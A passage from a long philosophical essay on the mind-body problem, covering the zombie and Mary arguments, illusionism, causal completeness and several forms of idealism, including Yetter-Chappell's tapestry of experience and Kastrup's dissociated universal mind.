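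The second premise is harder to defend, because being able to conceive of something may not show that it is possible. Before modern chemistry, people could coherently suppose that water was not H2O. Yet the American philosopher Saul Kripke persuaded most philosophers that if water is H2O, it could not have been anything else. Many physicalists similarly argue that zombies are conceivable but impossible.

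Chalmers answers that people who imagine water that isn't H2O are imagining something possible but describing it wrongly. There could have been a world in which some other substance, which philosophers call XYZ, filled the lakes and fell as rain, and their mistake is to call that substance water. To treat zombies the same way, a physicalist has to say what we describe wrongly when we imagine them. It can't be the absence of experience, because anything that feels like an experience of blue is one.

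A physicalist could instead reply that the world we imagine matches ours in everything physicists measure but lacks something that underlies it. Chalmers accepts this way out, but it leads to a view close to panpsychism, on which the underlying thing makes us conscious. Other physicalists who accept the first premise have to treat consciousness as the only case where a coherent idea matches no possibility at all.

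Physicalists can also reject the first premise. A student may think she can conceive of a theorem being false until she follows the proof, and future neuroscience might similarly show that zombies are inconceivable. Chalmers replies that more neuroscience would only tell us more about the brain's structure and function. He is right that nobody has suggested how such a proof might begin. But the premise concerns what an ideal reasoner could conceive, and our failure to find a contradiction in the idea of zombies is limited evidence about that.

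### What does Mary gain?

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow accept that something important happens to Mary but deny that she learns a fact. On their view, she gains abilities, such as imagining, remembering and recognising red. This explains why lectures could not have helped her. Reading every book about swimming doesn't enable anyone to swim either, and nobody concludes that there are non-physical facts about swimming.

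Jackson agrees that Mary gains abilities but thinks she gains something else too. Suppose that in her room she heard a lecture about whether we can know other minds. After seeing the tomato, she thinks she now knows what other people's experiences are like. Then she remembers the lecture and wonders whether she is generalising wildly from one case. She seems to be wondering whether something is true, and she can't be wondering about her abilities, since those stay the same throughout. This is a good reply, though Jackson says he has no proof, only a valid argument with very plausible premises.

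Other physicalists say that Mary gains a new concept of a fact she already knew. Someone may know that Samuel Clemens died in 1910 and later learn that Mark Twain did. She has learned something, but about the same death. Mary always knew that people who look at tomatoes are in a certain brain state, which we can call B. Once she has been in B herself, she can also think of it as "this". When she wonders whether other people have "this", she is asking whether they are in B. So this reply can account for her doubts after the lecture, which the ability reply could not.

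*Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* explains that defenders of the phenomenal concept strategy also hope to show in physical terms why we have phenomenal concepts. This would explain in physical terms why we find a gap between brain and experience even though, in their view, there isn't one.

But we usually have two concepts of one thing because we know it by different features. We might know Clemens as a boy from Missouri and Twain as the author of *Huckleberry Finn*. If Mary's new concept picks out B by how it feels, how it feels is a feature she had missed. If it only points to B as "something going on in me", it is hard to see why acquiring it was such a revelation. A physicalist can say that Mary's new thought is so vivid because she has to be in B, or recreate it in imagination, to think it. This explains why she could not have had the thought in her room, but not why being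 in B feels like anything.

### Water and H2O

Some physicalists think this last question needs no answer. We can ask how chemists found out that water is H2O, or why people once thought otherwise, but it makes no sense to ask why water comes with H2O, because they are the same thing. If seeing blue is brain state B, it also makes no sense to ask why B comes with seeing blue.

Chalmers thinks the two cases differ. Someone with a complete physical description of the world could work out that water is H2O, because the description would include what fills the lakes and boils in kettles. But nobody could work out from it that B is what it is like to see blue, so we would have to add this as a basic principle. Chalmers says that calling this principle an identity is "more akin to theft than to honest toil", because elsewhere in science, principles that nobody can derive from anything deeper are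 laws of nature, and laws connect different things.

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker deny that water differs from experience in this way, because nobody has defined "water" precisely enough to derive facts about it from physics. But people could surely recognise water from a full physical description without defining it, as they recognise chairs without defining "chair". So water and experience do seem to differ, though this does not show that experience isn't identical to something physical. Physicalists need a good reason to believe that the two are identical and not just connected by a law. Chalmers says that their main reason is a wish to save physicalism, but the causes of behaviour may give them a better one.

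### Is the blue look an illusion?

Illusionists such as Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish give a more radical reply. They deny that experiences have the feature nobody can explain, "phenomenal properties", which are the qualitative feels that philosophers have described as private, indescribable and directly known. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, Frankish (2016) compares these properties to spoon-bending. If someone seems to bend spoons by thought, we could rewrite physics, look for a known force that does it, or find out how the trick works. Frankish recommends taking the third approach to consciousness.

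Illusionists accept that people see cups, feel pain and are aware of their own sensory states, but they think this awareness gives a simplified and distorted picture of those states. Dennett compares this picture to a computer screen, where the folders and icons help people use the machine but look nothing like what happens inside it. Similarly, illusionists think introspection represents a complicated brain state as a simple feeling of blue.

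If illusionists are right, Mary gains new representations of her brain states but discovers no real phenomenal properties. Zombies are also much less troubling on this view. A zombie has the same introspective mechanisms as we do, so it is under the same illusion, and Frankish thinks that having an inner life consists in being under that illusion.

Frankish also argues that our belief in phenomenal properties, the special feel of experience, is unreliable. If weather balloons fully explain every report of a flying saucer, we have no reason to believe in saucers. Most dualists accept that brain processes fully explain why people say that experience has a special feel, since a zombie would say the same. So these reports are no evidence for the feel. This is a serious problem for dualists who think the feel has no effects, but less of a problem for physicalists who identify it with a brain state,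 because that state helps cause the reports. Frankish asks these physicalists what is left of the feel once they deny that it is private, indescribable or intrinsic. James Tartaglia agrees, in *What is at Stake in Illusionism?*, that there is no stable position between illusionism and giving up physicalism.

The obvious objection to illusionism is that an illusion is itself an experience. A mirage isn't water, but it does look like something. Likewise, if a person's experience of blue seems to her to have a certain feel, then surely it has one. Frankish replies in *Not Disillusioned* (2016) that this assumes the very point in dispute. When he says that experience seems to have a feel, he means that a brain process represents it as having one, and that process need not have a feel itself.

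This makes illusionism consistent, but people still have to give up a belief that seems more certain to them than almost any theory. Frankish argues that we could be wrong, because we cannot use introspection to check introspection, and the feel of an experience does not show up when scientists examine the brain from outside. Chalmers answers that a person's evidence for the blue look is the look itself, not her tendency to report it. At this point, each side can appeal to little except what it finds obvious. Illusionists could strengthen their position by explaining in detail how the brain produces such a convincing illusion, which Frankish admits he has not done.

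### The case for physicalism

Physicalists also have a positive argument, which concerns what experiences do. Someone sees her cup and reaches for it. The argument goes:

1. Experiences have physical effects, as when seeing the cup makes a hand move.
2. Every physical event has a complete physical cause.
3. Physical events do not regularly have two separate and complete causes.
4. Therefore experiences are physical.

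Two assassins might happen to shoot the same man at the same moment, but it would be strange if something like this happened whenever anyone moved a hand. The second premise, which philosophers call the causal completeness of physics, rests on a long record of research. According to *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism*, a summary of the philosopher David Papineau's work on the history of this premise, the evidence for it became overwhelming only in the middle of the twentieth century, when physicalism also became the dominant view. By then, physiologists had found electrical and chemical processes in nerve cells, and no sign of a separate mental force.

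Completeness is not a law of physics. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* argues that the laws do not entail it, and that it is hard to support from past successes if, as some philosophers think, there is no causation in fundamental physics. The second premise may therefore need a more careful statement. But scientists can still ask whether anything non-physical ever affects when a nerve cell fires, and they have no evidence that anything does.

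Dualists can deny the first premise or the second. Those who deny the second often appeal to quantum physics. If they deny the first, the blue look of the cup has no effect on anything, not even on the person's saying that it looks blue. Chalmers thinks this view is coherent but inelegant, because it makes the match between people's reports and their experiences a lucky coincidence.

The argument therefore gives physicalists an independent reason to identify seeing blue with a brain state, which Chalmers said they lacked. It is a much weaker objection to realist idealism, which holds that physical causes consist of experience. On that view, the experience and the brain activity are not rival causes of the hand's movement. The argument shows that experience is not separate from physical causes, but it does not show which of them is more basic.

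Physicalists also point to science's record of explaining things that once seemed beyond it. Dennett suggests that a vitalist, who thought living things needed a special non-physical principle, might have spoken of a "hard problem" of life. Chalmers replies that vitalists wanted to explain things such as growth and reproduction, and merely doubted that a mechanism could do them, so nothing was left to explain once biologists had found the mechanisms.

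In *Reply to Jerry Coyne* (2019), the panpsychist philosopher Philip Goff argues that physical science succeeded because Galileo designed it to deal with quantities and leave out the qualities of experience, so its success elsewhere does not suggest that it will explain those qualities. This weakens the argument from past success but does not show that physicalists will fail, since scientists have often extended their methods to things they had first set aside.

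The science of consciousness cannot yet settle whether physicalism can explain consciousness. In *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) call the biophysical basis of consciousness a "substantial challenge" for this century. In *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, Highfield (2026) reports that two senior researchers, Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, think the field's grand theories have not proved useful enough.

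### Goff and Veit

In February 2026, Goff argued about this for five days with Walter Veit, a philosopher who thinks science can explain consciousness. Veit (2026) published the exchange that December as *My Debate With Philip Goff* and wrote that neither side had really won.

Goff asked only whether a neuroscientist blind from birth could ever know what it is like to see red. He did not claim that introspection is infallible or that it tells us what consciousness is like in every creature, though critics often attribute such claims to his side.

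Veit answered that she could learn something about it, just as researchers who study bats understand better than the rest of us what it is like to be a bat. Goff agreed that she could learn the "quantitative structure" of colour experience, such as, presumably, which colours look more alike, but asked whether she would know its "qualitative character". Veit's examples show that knowing what an experience is like comes in degrees. But Goff needs to claim only that her knowledge would be incomplete, which Veit's examples do not refute.

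Veit preferred to pose a dilemma. If science sometimes explains the fundamental nature of things without consciousness, Goff needs a reason to think that consciousness is different. If science never explains the fundamental nature of anything, the gap Mary finds is not special to consciousness. Panpsychists typically accept that science never does, and say that experience is the one case where we know what a thing is like in itself. So Goff and Veit agree about what the blind scientist could learn from her books, but disagree about whether anything she could not learn from them is a further fact that needs explaining.

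### If the arguments succeed

If Mary does learn a new fact, or zombies are possible, physicalism is false, but neither would show which alternative is true. In 2002, Chalmers thought the best remaining options were dualism, with or without the mind affecting the body, and the view that the intrinsic nature of physical things is experience or something that gives rise to it. He mentioned Berkeley's kind of idealism only briefly, because it leaves the order in our experience unexplained.

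All of these views strike many people as strange, but that is not much of a reason to prefer physicalism. Schwitzgebel argues in *Consciousness, cosmology, and the collapse of common sense* that every serious theory of consciousness has bizarre consequences. If complex information processing and intelligent responses are enough to make a brain conscious, he asks, why wouldn't the United States be conscious too? It also processes information and responds to threats.

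Idealists who use the arguments against physicalism must also claim that the cup consists of experience, which dualists reject. Mary's discovery is about how the cup looks to people, so it gives no reason to believe this claim. The zombie argument fits idealism less well than dualism. A dualist can say that there could have been a world physically just like ours but without any experience. So can Pelczar, because his potentials could exist without ever producing an experience. But an idealist who thinks the cup consists of a universal mind's actual experience cannot, because on her view a world without experience would have no cups.

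## Can a world made of experience exist independently of us?

Realist idealists agree with physicalists that a blue cup in a shut drawer exists whether or not any of us is thinking about it. But they think the cup consists of experience that isn't ours. The arguments about Mary and zombies don't show this, so realist idealists usually rely on an argument about matter.

### What physics leaves out

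Physicists describe an electron's charge by how the electron attracts and repels other charged things, just as they describe the cup's mass by its effects. These descriptions cover what matter does, but not its intrinsic nature. Russell and the astronomer Arthur Eddington pointed out this gap in the 1920s. Eddington compared the findings of physics to readings on dials, and both men thought that the only intrinsic qualities we know are those of our own experience.

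Adams (2007), in *Idealism Vindicated*, recalls having a similar thought at about fifteen, while pulling up blades of grass. His science teacher had explained that colours and smells are only ways things appear to us. That left the size and shape of the blade, and he felt that something had to fill them. He thought of pencils he had broken open, which were yellow outside and mostly pink inside, but the pink was just another colour. Breaking a cup would not help either, since it would only expose more surfaces.

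His mature argument goes roughly like this:

1. A cup cannot consist only of shape, position and powers to affect other things. Something must have the shape and the powers.
2. Physicists describe only shapes, positions, powers and the like.
3. The only qualities we know that could fill the gap are qualities of experience, such as the look of blue or the feel of pain.
4. Therefore we should think of the cup as having qualities of experience, or qualities very like them.

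To support the first premise, Adams asks us to suppose that one thing is a power to cause a second, which is a power to cause a third, and so on. He compares this to having money in a world where there is nothing to buy except more money. Some philosophers think structure is all there is. They might point to chess, where a piece is a bishop because of how it moves, and two people can play without a board by calling out their moves. But the players still have to speak or remember the moves, so even this game consists of something besides its rules. The premise is plausible, though Adams admits he is relying on intuition.

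The third premise depends on the view that colours exist only in the mind. A naive realist can say that the cup's own blueness, which is not mental, fills its shape. Adams acknowledges that some philosophers still believe this and that a full defence of idealism would have to answer them.

Adams's argument is weakest where it concludes that every intrinsic quality resembles experience. He says he knows of no proof of this, but he gives four reasons for thinking so. One is that if we know nothing about a quality, we can't be confident that it isn't mental. That is true, but we can't be confident that it is mental either. Another is that we understand the universe better if we explain it with qualities we know. But we know these qualities only from our own case, and if they belong to matter at all, it is the matter in our brains, which is very unusual. We shouldn't conclude from it that all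 other matter has similar qualities.

His appeal to simplicity is better. We already have to accept qualities of experience, and a theory that adds a wholly different kind is more complicated. This gives idealists an advantage, provided that qualities of experience can do everything the other kind would have done.

Adams's last reason is his suspicion that when we ask what a cup is like in itself, we are borrowing the idea from what it is like to see red or to be in pain. If so, perhaps only something with an inner life can be like anything in itself. But people also ask what the weather is like without supposing that it feels anything. Someone who asks what a cup is like in itself may only want to know which qualities it has apart from its effects.

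The conclusion also allows for qualities that merely resemble those of experience, so a neutral monist could accept it. Bolender tries to rule this out in *An argument for idealism*. He argues that the intrinsic qualities of physical things must occupy space in the way that colours occupy a visual field, and that a visual field cannot exist without someone who is aware of it. But even if a visual field needs a viewer, it doesn't follow that every space does.

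In *Physicalism and the Intrinsic Nature of Consciousness*, Lewtas uses a similar contrast for a more limited purpose, to argue that physicalism is false. He argues that physical properties, as physicalists must understand them, all concern how things relate to other things, while consciousness has some intrinsic properties. A physicalist can reply that matter has an intrinsic nature that physicists don't describe, and that experience is one form of it. Even if Lewtas is right about people, his argument doesn't show that objects such as cups are made of experience.

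### A tapestry of experience

Yetter-Chappell (2025), in *The view from everywhere*, offers a detailed account of what a cup made of experience might be. She first set out the theory in the 2018 chapter "Idealism Without God", which begins with Berkeley's view that the cup in the drawer exists because God perceives it. Yetter-Chappell points out that only God's sensory experiences, such as the blue look and the smooth feel, contribute to the cup's existence, and that God's beliefs, wishes and plans do not. Her theory keeps these sensory experiences without the rest of God.

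What remains is a vast unity of consciousness, which she compares to a tapestry. It contains the cup's appearance from every angle and to every possible kind of perceiver, including insects and bats. These are actual experiences, whereas Pelczar thinks cups consist only of potentials for experience. They belong to no human or animal, so the cup would exist even if there were no people.

Blueness, smoothness and roundness must be related in the right way to make up a cup. On Yetter-Chappell's view, the relations that hold our own experiences together also give the physical world its structure. One of these is the unity of consciousness, which joins seeing a cup, feeling a draught and hearing the doorbell into a single experience when one person has all three, but not when they are divided among three people. A closer relation joins the blue to the shape of the cup rather than the shape of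 the desk. Spatial relations within experience place the cup to the right of a laptop.

One difficulty is that the cup would have to be blue all over and also, for someone whose colours were inverted, orange all over. Yetter-Chappell, in *Idealism and the Best of All (Subjectively Indistinguishable) Possible Worlds*, replies that each experience in the tapestry comes with a perspective, so the cup can be blue all over from one perspective and orange all over from another without contradiction. She models this on a God who thinks "blue from here, orange from there", but her theory removes God's thoughts and keeps only the experiences. A thought can mention a perspective that nobody occupies, but it is less clear what would tie an experience of orange to such a perspective.

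The tapestry obeys the laws of physics. The law of conservation of energy, for example, doesn't specify whether the thing with the energy consists of experience. Scientists who look at the cup with an electron microscope find molecules and atoms, and Yetter-Chappell thinks the tapestry contains experiences of these too. She thinks the cup's blueness is distinct from these experiences, and that further laws produce it when the right molecules are in place, much as dualists think laws connect brain activity with experience. She regards this as natural because science never finds blueness among the molecules, but it means she needs more laws than a physicalist does.

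The larger problem is explaining why experiences of the same thing change together. When the cup cracks, how it looks from the window, how it looks under a microscope and how it appears to a bat must all change in matching ways. Yetter-Chappell accepts that this can't be "just a brute miracle". She suggests that the unity of the tapestry explains it, just as lifting one thread of a real tapestry lifts the others. Similarly, if a line appears across a blue circle in your visual field, it divides the blue and the circle at once.

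This works for the blue and the circle because they occupy the same place in a single view. The looks of a cup from different sides are related in a more complicated way. A crack on the far side changes the look from the window but not the look from the door. To work out which looks must change, and how, we need to know the cup's shape, and a physicalist can say that this one shape explains all the looks. Yetter-Chappell suggests instead that higher laws might coordinate the laws for each view. They could do so only if they included all the information about perspective that the shape would otherwise provide. The explanatory objection therefore applies to her too, though less severely than to phenomenalists, because she believes in something that exists when nobody is looking.

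### Sharing part of the cup

The theory's main attraction is how it explains perception. Yetter-Chappell accepts the usual account of the causal process from the cup's glaze to the brain. She thinks this process ends with the person's mind overlapping with the cup, whereas an indirect realist thinks it ends with a new experience that represents the cup. The cup's blue look from Ann's chair is already part of the tapestry, and when Ann sees the cup, that same look also becomes part of her mind.

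If Ann hallucinates a blue cup, her brain activity produces a new experience of blue, which belongs to her mind and not to the tapestry. This could feel exactly like seeing a real cup, but when she sees a real one, the blue is also part of the physical world.

The argument from hallucination was a problem for naive realists because the same brain activity can occur with or without a cup. Yetter-Chappell can reply that brain activity is only part of the cause of an experience. She proposes laws that also depend on the person's surroundings. When the right causal chain connects the brain to a cup, the laws join an existing look to the person's mind, and when there is no cup, they create a new one. This is consistent, but it is odd for such laws to depend on what is across the room. It is even odder with distant stars, because if a star exploded before its light reached Ann, her mind would have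 to overlap with something that no longer exists.

The theory also requires that the unity of consciousness is not transitive. A relation is transitive if, whenever it links A to B and B to C, it links A to C. "Taller than" is transitive, but "lives next door to" is not. If the unity of consciousness were transitive, then:

1. Ann's toothache is unified with the blue look she sees.
2. In the tapestry, that blue look is unified with the look of the cup's far side.
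3. Therefore Ann's toothache is unified with the look of the far side.

Ann would then experience the back of the cup while looking at the front. By the same reasoning, she would experience everything else in the universe, including the toothache of anyone else looking at the cup.

Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne argue that the relation is transitive, Luke Roelofs argues that it isn't, and Yetter-Chappell finds the arguments for transitivity unconvincing. Ann can't settle the question by introspection, because she can notice only the experiences in her own mind. One reason to doubt transitivity is that the character of an experience seems to depend on what accompanies it. A grey patch, for example, looks lighter beside a black one. If different experiences accompany the blue look in Ann's mind and in the tapestry, it may not be the same look in both. Yetter-Chappell could answer that the blue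 itself stays the same, just as a brick at the corner of a house belongs to two walls without changing.

If Yetter-Chappell is right, the cup is blue in just the way it looks blue, and Ann is as directly aware of it as she is of her toothache. Naive realists want to say this too, but Yetter-Chappell doubts they can explain how something non-mental could be part of an experience. They could define "experience" so that it includes the cup, but she thinks a new definition wouldn't make anyone more directly aware of the cup.

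She considers whether this is wishful thinking, like believing in cosmic justice because it would be nice. She answers that someone who compared complete theories without preconceptions would expect the world to be as it seems, and would give up that expectation only for a good reason. This is a fair point about the blueness, but the cup, as she describes it, also has appearances for bats and for people with inverted colours, and nothing in Ann's experience suggests that these appearances are part of it.

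This benefit may also be possible without idealism. Smithson (2025) argues in *The Phenomenal Construction of Ordinary Objects* that ordinary objects such as trees and books consist in coherent patterns of actual and possible experience, somewhat as a rainbow does. He assumes that an independent physical reality causes these experiences. People can then be directly aware of a cup and its colour, while physics describes something that need not be mental. The drawback is that the cup itself is not part of the underlying reality.

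Yetter-Chappell defends idealism as a theory that might be true of our world, and accepts that there could have been a material world that seemed the same to its inhabitants. According to *Helen interviewed on Idealism* (2021), a blog post about an online interview, she gave idealism about a 30 per cent chance of being true.

### Whose experience is it?

Yetter-Chappell thinks that whatever sustains the cup need not be a god in any recognisable sense. But it consists of experience, and experience normally belongs to someone. She says her theory is compatible with a cosmic mind having these experiences, and also with nobody having them. She prefers a position between the two, which draws on the philosopher Galen Strawson. On this view the tapestry has an experiencer, but the experiencer is nothing over and above the experiences.

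Defenders of theistic idealism have replied that this position is unstable. The experiencer would perceive every appearance of every object at once. If it is a real subject, it has an enormous mind and starts to resemble the God she removed. If it is only another name for the tapestry, then nobody is having the experiences.

She can answer that size makes no difference. A heap is nothing over and above its grains, whether it has ten or a million. If Ann is nothing over and above her experiences, the same can be true of a much larger subject. Someone who thinks Ann is something more has a reason to reject Strawson's view of people, but this problem is not specific to the tapestry. A large subject without beliefs or purposes is also very different from Berkeley's God.

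Theistic idealists also ask why the experiences that make up the world are combined as they are at any one moment. For example, the blue of a cup belongs with the cup's shape and not with the shape of a tree three miles away. They say laws of nature explain how the combination changes from one moment to the next, but not why these experiences belong together now. They think a God who experienced the whole world in a single act would explain this.

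But some laws apply within a single moment. Gauss's law, for example, relates the electric charge inside a region to the electric field around it at the same instant. An idealist could similarly propose laws about which experiences can belong together, although this would add to an already long list of laws. Physicalists, too, need more than laws to explain why there is a cup here and a tree there. They appeal to an earlier arrangement of matter, and eventually to one they can't explain. Theists have to explain why God experiences this world and not another. Yetter-Chappell grants that theistic idealists can keep all the advantages she claims for her theory, so the question is whether adding God would explain enough to be worthwhile.

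### Particles, space and causes

Chalmers examines whether micro-idealism and cosmic idealism can fit what physicists have discovered. Micro-idealists hold that a cup consists of the experiences of its particles. In their view, some simple experience plays the role that physicists call "having mass", so experience can affect the world without breaking any laws of physics. Micro-idealism fits the argument from structure well, but it is hard to see how it could account for space.

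The rim of the cup is ten centimetres from its base, and on most views distance is a relation between things. A micro-idealist therefore needs a relation between separate subjects that consists entirely in experience. The unity of consciousness is an experiential relation, but it normally holds within a single subject. Empathy connects different people, but it seems to consist in what happens in each person's own mind, and Chalmers thinks the same is true of joint attention. Perhaps each particle instead has an experience that fixes its own position, like a set of coordinates, but this would be hard to reconcile with modern physics.

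The problem may remain even if space and time arise from something more basic, as some physicists suspect. Chalmers notes that most theories of this kind start from another space, or from something with a geometry, so the micro-idealist would face the same question there. She could instead accept that space is not mental. Adams calls this position panpsychism, and reserves "idealism" in the narrow sense for the view that spatial relations consist in features of experience or of something like experience.

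To show that idealism in this sense is possible, Adams imagines God thinking of every possible set of four numbers, representing positions in space and time. God marks some sets "occupied" and gives people experiences of a cup when the occupied sets form the right pattern. The laws of physics describe the rules God follows in marking them. This accounts for space, but it makes the cup a pattern of numbers in God's mind, and Adams began by complaining that structure alone is too hollow to be a thing. He can say that God's thinking is not hollow, but the cup still lacks the quality of its own that he was looking for in the grass.

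*Does panpsychism entail anti-realism?* (2026) criticises panpsychists for assuming that the world has a structure, often spatial, that is independent of observers. In *Panpsychism and the First-Person Perspective*, Ramm develops a form of idealism without this assumption. He follows the philosopher and mystic Douglas Harding, who described reality as a network of observers that exist only by appearing to one another. A person looks like a human being from a few metres away, like a mass of cells from very close up and like a planet from the moon. On Ramm's interpretation, the distance between two observers consists in how far apart they appear to others and how they appear to each other.

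Ramm says he doesn't have a full account of space. His network also seems open to the objection Adams raised against powers. If each observer is nothing in itself and only reflects the others, then there is nothing for any of them to reflect.

If some experience plays the role of mass, why should it make a cup hard to push? Chalmers discusses a proposal by Hedda Hassel Mørch that some experiences have their effects by their very nature, as pain makes a creature avoid whatever hurts it. The idea is attractive for pain, but no familiar feeling seems like it would naturally make two electrons repel each other with a quarter of the force when they are twice as far apart.

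Adams has an answer to part of this difficulty. A feeling could have an exact intensity even if nobody could judge it exactly by introspection, and physicists measure mass only by its effects. This explains how feelings could come in precise amounts, but not why a given amount has a given effect. A physicalist who believes in a hidden intrinsic nature also has to explain that.

The physical world may not contain the small, separate things that micro-idealists start from. In quantum mechanics, two particles can share a state that we cannot describe by giving a state for each of them. Perhaps only the universe as a whole has a complete state of its own. There may also be no smallest level of things, in which case there are no basic particles to have the basic experiences.

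For these reasons Chalmers thinks cosmic idealism is more promising. On the version he favours, a single mind has experiences whose structure matches the structure of the physical universe. Space is less of a problem, because we know of spatial relations within one mind, as when one patch of colour appears to the left of another. It is also easier to understand how one experience could lead to another in the same mind. And if the basic physical properties belong to the universe as a whole, that fits cosmic idealism too.

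Chalmers still sees obstacles. Nobody has explained how experience could have the structure that relativity requires, with no single "now" for the whole universe. If every universe is part of a larger one, there is no complete universe for the cosmic mind to match. A cosmic idealist also has to explain how one universal mind could constitute many separate minds like ours.

### A mind shaped like physics

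The cosmic mind is also very unlike any mind we know. If its experiences match the structure of physics and include nothing more, it seems to do little or no thinking, reasoning or valuing. Chalmers calls this the austerity problem, and sees no clear reason why a cosmic mind, if there is one, would be so bare.

An idealist could say that the physical universe is only part of the cosmic mind's life. But then she has to believe in mental activity that goes beyond anything physics requires and seems to make no difference to what we observe. Chalmers calls this "excess baggage". He sketches one way to give the extra activity a purpose. Perhaps an extremely intelligent being is imagining our universe in detail to learn how such a universe would turn out. Its reasoning and curiosity would then sustain the physical world, and the cup would be a small part of what it imagines.

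Chalmers supports this picture by adapting an argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If such beings simulate many universes in their own minds, most creatures will live in simulated universes, so we probably do too. But Chalmers admits that the simulations might not be conscious. In that case the cup would consist of unconscious thought, which might depend on something non-mental.

Austerity is compatible with idealism. Idealists need only claim that the world consists of experience, and a newborn baby presumably feels warmth without reasoning about it. But austerity weakens the argument from structure. That argument was appealing because we know what experience is like, and so have some idea of what the cup might be like in itself. Chalmers thinks that the cosmic mind's experiences are most likely very different from any human experience. If so, a cosmic idealist can say hardly more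 than a physicalist about what the cup is like in itself. Yetter-Chappell can say more, because in her view the cup consists partly of familiar qualities such as blueness and smoothness. But these qualities don't have the structure that physicists describe, so she needs extra laws to connect the blueness with the molecules.

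## How could one universal mind contain many separate minds?

Cosmic idealists think that a blue cup on a desk consists of the experience of one universal mind. They have to say the same about the people looking at the cup. Ann sees the side facing her and has a toothache, while Ben, across the desk, sees the handle and feels fine. Neither can have the other's view or feel the other's toothache. Chalmers thinks it is a very serious problem to explain how a universal mind could make up distinct minds like these. He calls this the constitution problem.

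### Combining minds and dividing them

Panpsychists who think that particles have experience face this problem in reverse. They have to explain how a great many tiny minds could add up to Ann's, which philosophers call the combination problem. For both views, Chalmers asks how some subjects could make up others, and where Ann's experience gets its qualities and its structure. It is hard to see how the experience of a particle, or of a universe, could yield the taste of coffee. And if the underlying experience has the structure that physicists describe, both views have to explain how something so complex could give rise to a simple scene with a cup in the middle.

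Sam Coleman argues that subjects cannot combine, and Kastrup (2018) agrees in *The Universe in Consciousness*. When hydrogen and oxygen combine into water, the atoms still exist. But suppose one tiny subject sees only blue, another sees only red, and together they form a subject who sees purple. The blue and the red might survive in the purple in some altered form, but the point of view from which there is only blue seems to be gone.

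A panpsychist can reply that the small subject might go on seeing only blue while belonging to a larger subject that sees more, as a room with one window can belong to a house with ten. This removes the contradiction, but it does not explain why a collection of small points of view should produce a large one.

Cosmic idealists start with the largest mind, so they have nothing to combine. But Chalmers adapts an argument that Goff used against panpsychists in 2009:

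1. We can conceive of the universal mind, with all its experiences, existing without any other subject.
2. If we can conceive of this, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If the universal mind constituted our minds, it could not exist with all its experiences unless we existed too.
4. Therefore the universal mind does not constitute our minds.

The third premise follows from what constitution is, since if all the threads are in the right arrangement, the cloth exists too. The second premise moves from conceivability to possibility, as the zombie argument also does. An idealist who rejects physicalism because of the zombie argument can hardly object to this move, but one who relies on the argument about the intrinsic nature of matter can.

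The first premise could rest on a general principle that we can conceive of any subject without the others. This is plausible for Ann and Ben, but nobody can conceive of a complete house without its kitchen, so relying on the principle assumes that our minds are not parts of a larger one. A more direct support is that the idea of a mind that experiences everything does not seem to require another subject who experiences only Ann's share.

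Idealists could say that we don't understand the universal mind well enough to trust this impression. But Chalmers points out that we arguably do understand experience well enough to see that one subject cannot make up another. A theory that appeals to unknown properties is less vulnerable to this objection because nobody can say what those properties rule out. Idealists usually count it as an advantage that we know what experience is, but here that knowledge supports the objection to their view.

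### Kastrup's dissociated universe

Kastrup has the most detailed answer. He thinks there is only one consciousness, and that particular experiences are related to it as a dance is to the dancer. In a healthy human mind, a feeling may call up a memory, and the memory a thought. Kastrup pictures these associations as a network in which every point can be reached from every other. He takes the human mind as the best available guide to the universal mind, and supposes that the universal mind's contents are connected in the same way.

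Sometimes connections in a human mind break, and part of the mind becomes unreachable from the rest. Psychiatrists call this dissociation, and in severe cases they call the separate parts "alters". Kastrup proposes that Ann and Ben are alters of the universal consciousness. In his 2017 paper, he compares an alter to database entries that nobody has indexed, which are still in the database but can't be found by a search.

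Mental contents outside an alter can still affect it, much as feelings that someone has lost touch with can affect her behaviour. According to Kastrup, perception is what this influence feels like from inside. He calls all the universal mind's contents other than perceptions "thoughts". Ann and Ben see the same blue cup because the same thoughts surround and affect them both, but the thoughts themselves are not blue. Kastrup follows the psychologist Donald Hoffman, who compares perception to the icons on a computer screen, much as Dennett does with introspection. On this view, evolution gave us a coded summary of our surroundings because it helped us survive. On Yetter-Chappell's theory, by contrast, the blue look is itself part of the cup.

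Ann is also part of Ben's surroundings, so she must look like something to him, and what he sees is her living body. For Kastrup, her body is how her experiences appear from the outside, including many that she cannot report. He concludes that death ends the dissociation but not consciousness. On this view, the universe contained thoughts but no perceptions before the first organism existed.

The theory gives a clear account of why people share a world, but it is less clear that broken associations explain why minds are private. Ann can see the cup and hear a car outside at the same moment without one reminding her of the other. Some chain of associations may connect them, but chains also connect the cup to memories she isn't recalling now. So whether one experience can call up another is a different question from whether one person has both together. Kastrup could say that dissociation also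 breaks the unity of consciousness between Ann's experiences and Ben's, but that only restates the fact he set out to explain.

Kastrup also needs a criterion for which things are alters, and he chooses life. Ann can feel a touch on her skin and move her arm just by intending to, but she can do neither with the cup. We can choose whether to count a mug's handle as a separate thing, but not whether our skin is part of us. Kastrup extends this to everything that metabolises, including amoebae, some of which build vase-shaped shells from grains of sand. He excludes robots and language programs because people designed them to imitate living things. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, build on his theory and conclude that an artificial intelligence is at best "a functional mimic", because they take a living body to be the necessary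 physical sign of a mind. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, think that we can ask which forms of organisation go with which experiences without first settling what consciousness is. They seem right about idealism in general, since an idealist could hold that a certain kind of information processing, in cells or in silicon, is what a separate mind looks like from outside. Kastrup's added claim about metabolism is what excludes computers, and his evidence for experience in amoebae is partly their behaviour, a kind of evidence he discounts in machines.

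### The woman who was blind and sighted

Kastrup prefers dissociation to other explanations mainly because it actually happens. People with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, seem to have several identities with different names, characters and memories. He relies most on the case of a German patient whose sight depended on which identity was present.

Waldvogel, Ullrich and Strasburger's *Blind und sehend in einer Person* (2007) first reported the case of a woman who had lost her sight after a head injury. A university eye clinic had diagnosed cortical blindness, which normally results from damage to the brain's visual areas. She came to therapy with a guide dog and showed more than ten identities. In the fourth year of therapy, just after a session, she recognised some words on a magazine cover while in the identity of a teenage boy. Over the following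 months more of her identities regained their sight while others remained blind, and she could switch between sighted and blind states within seconds.

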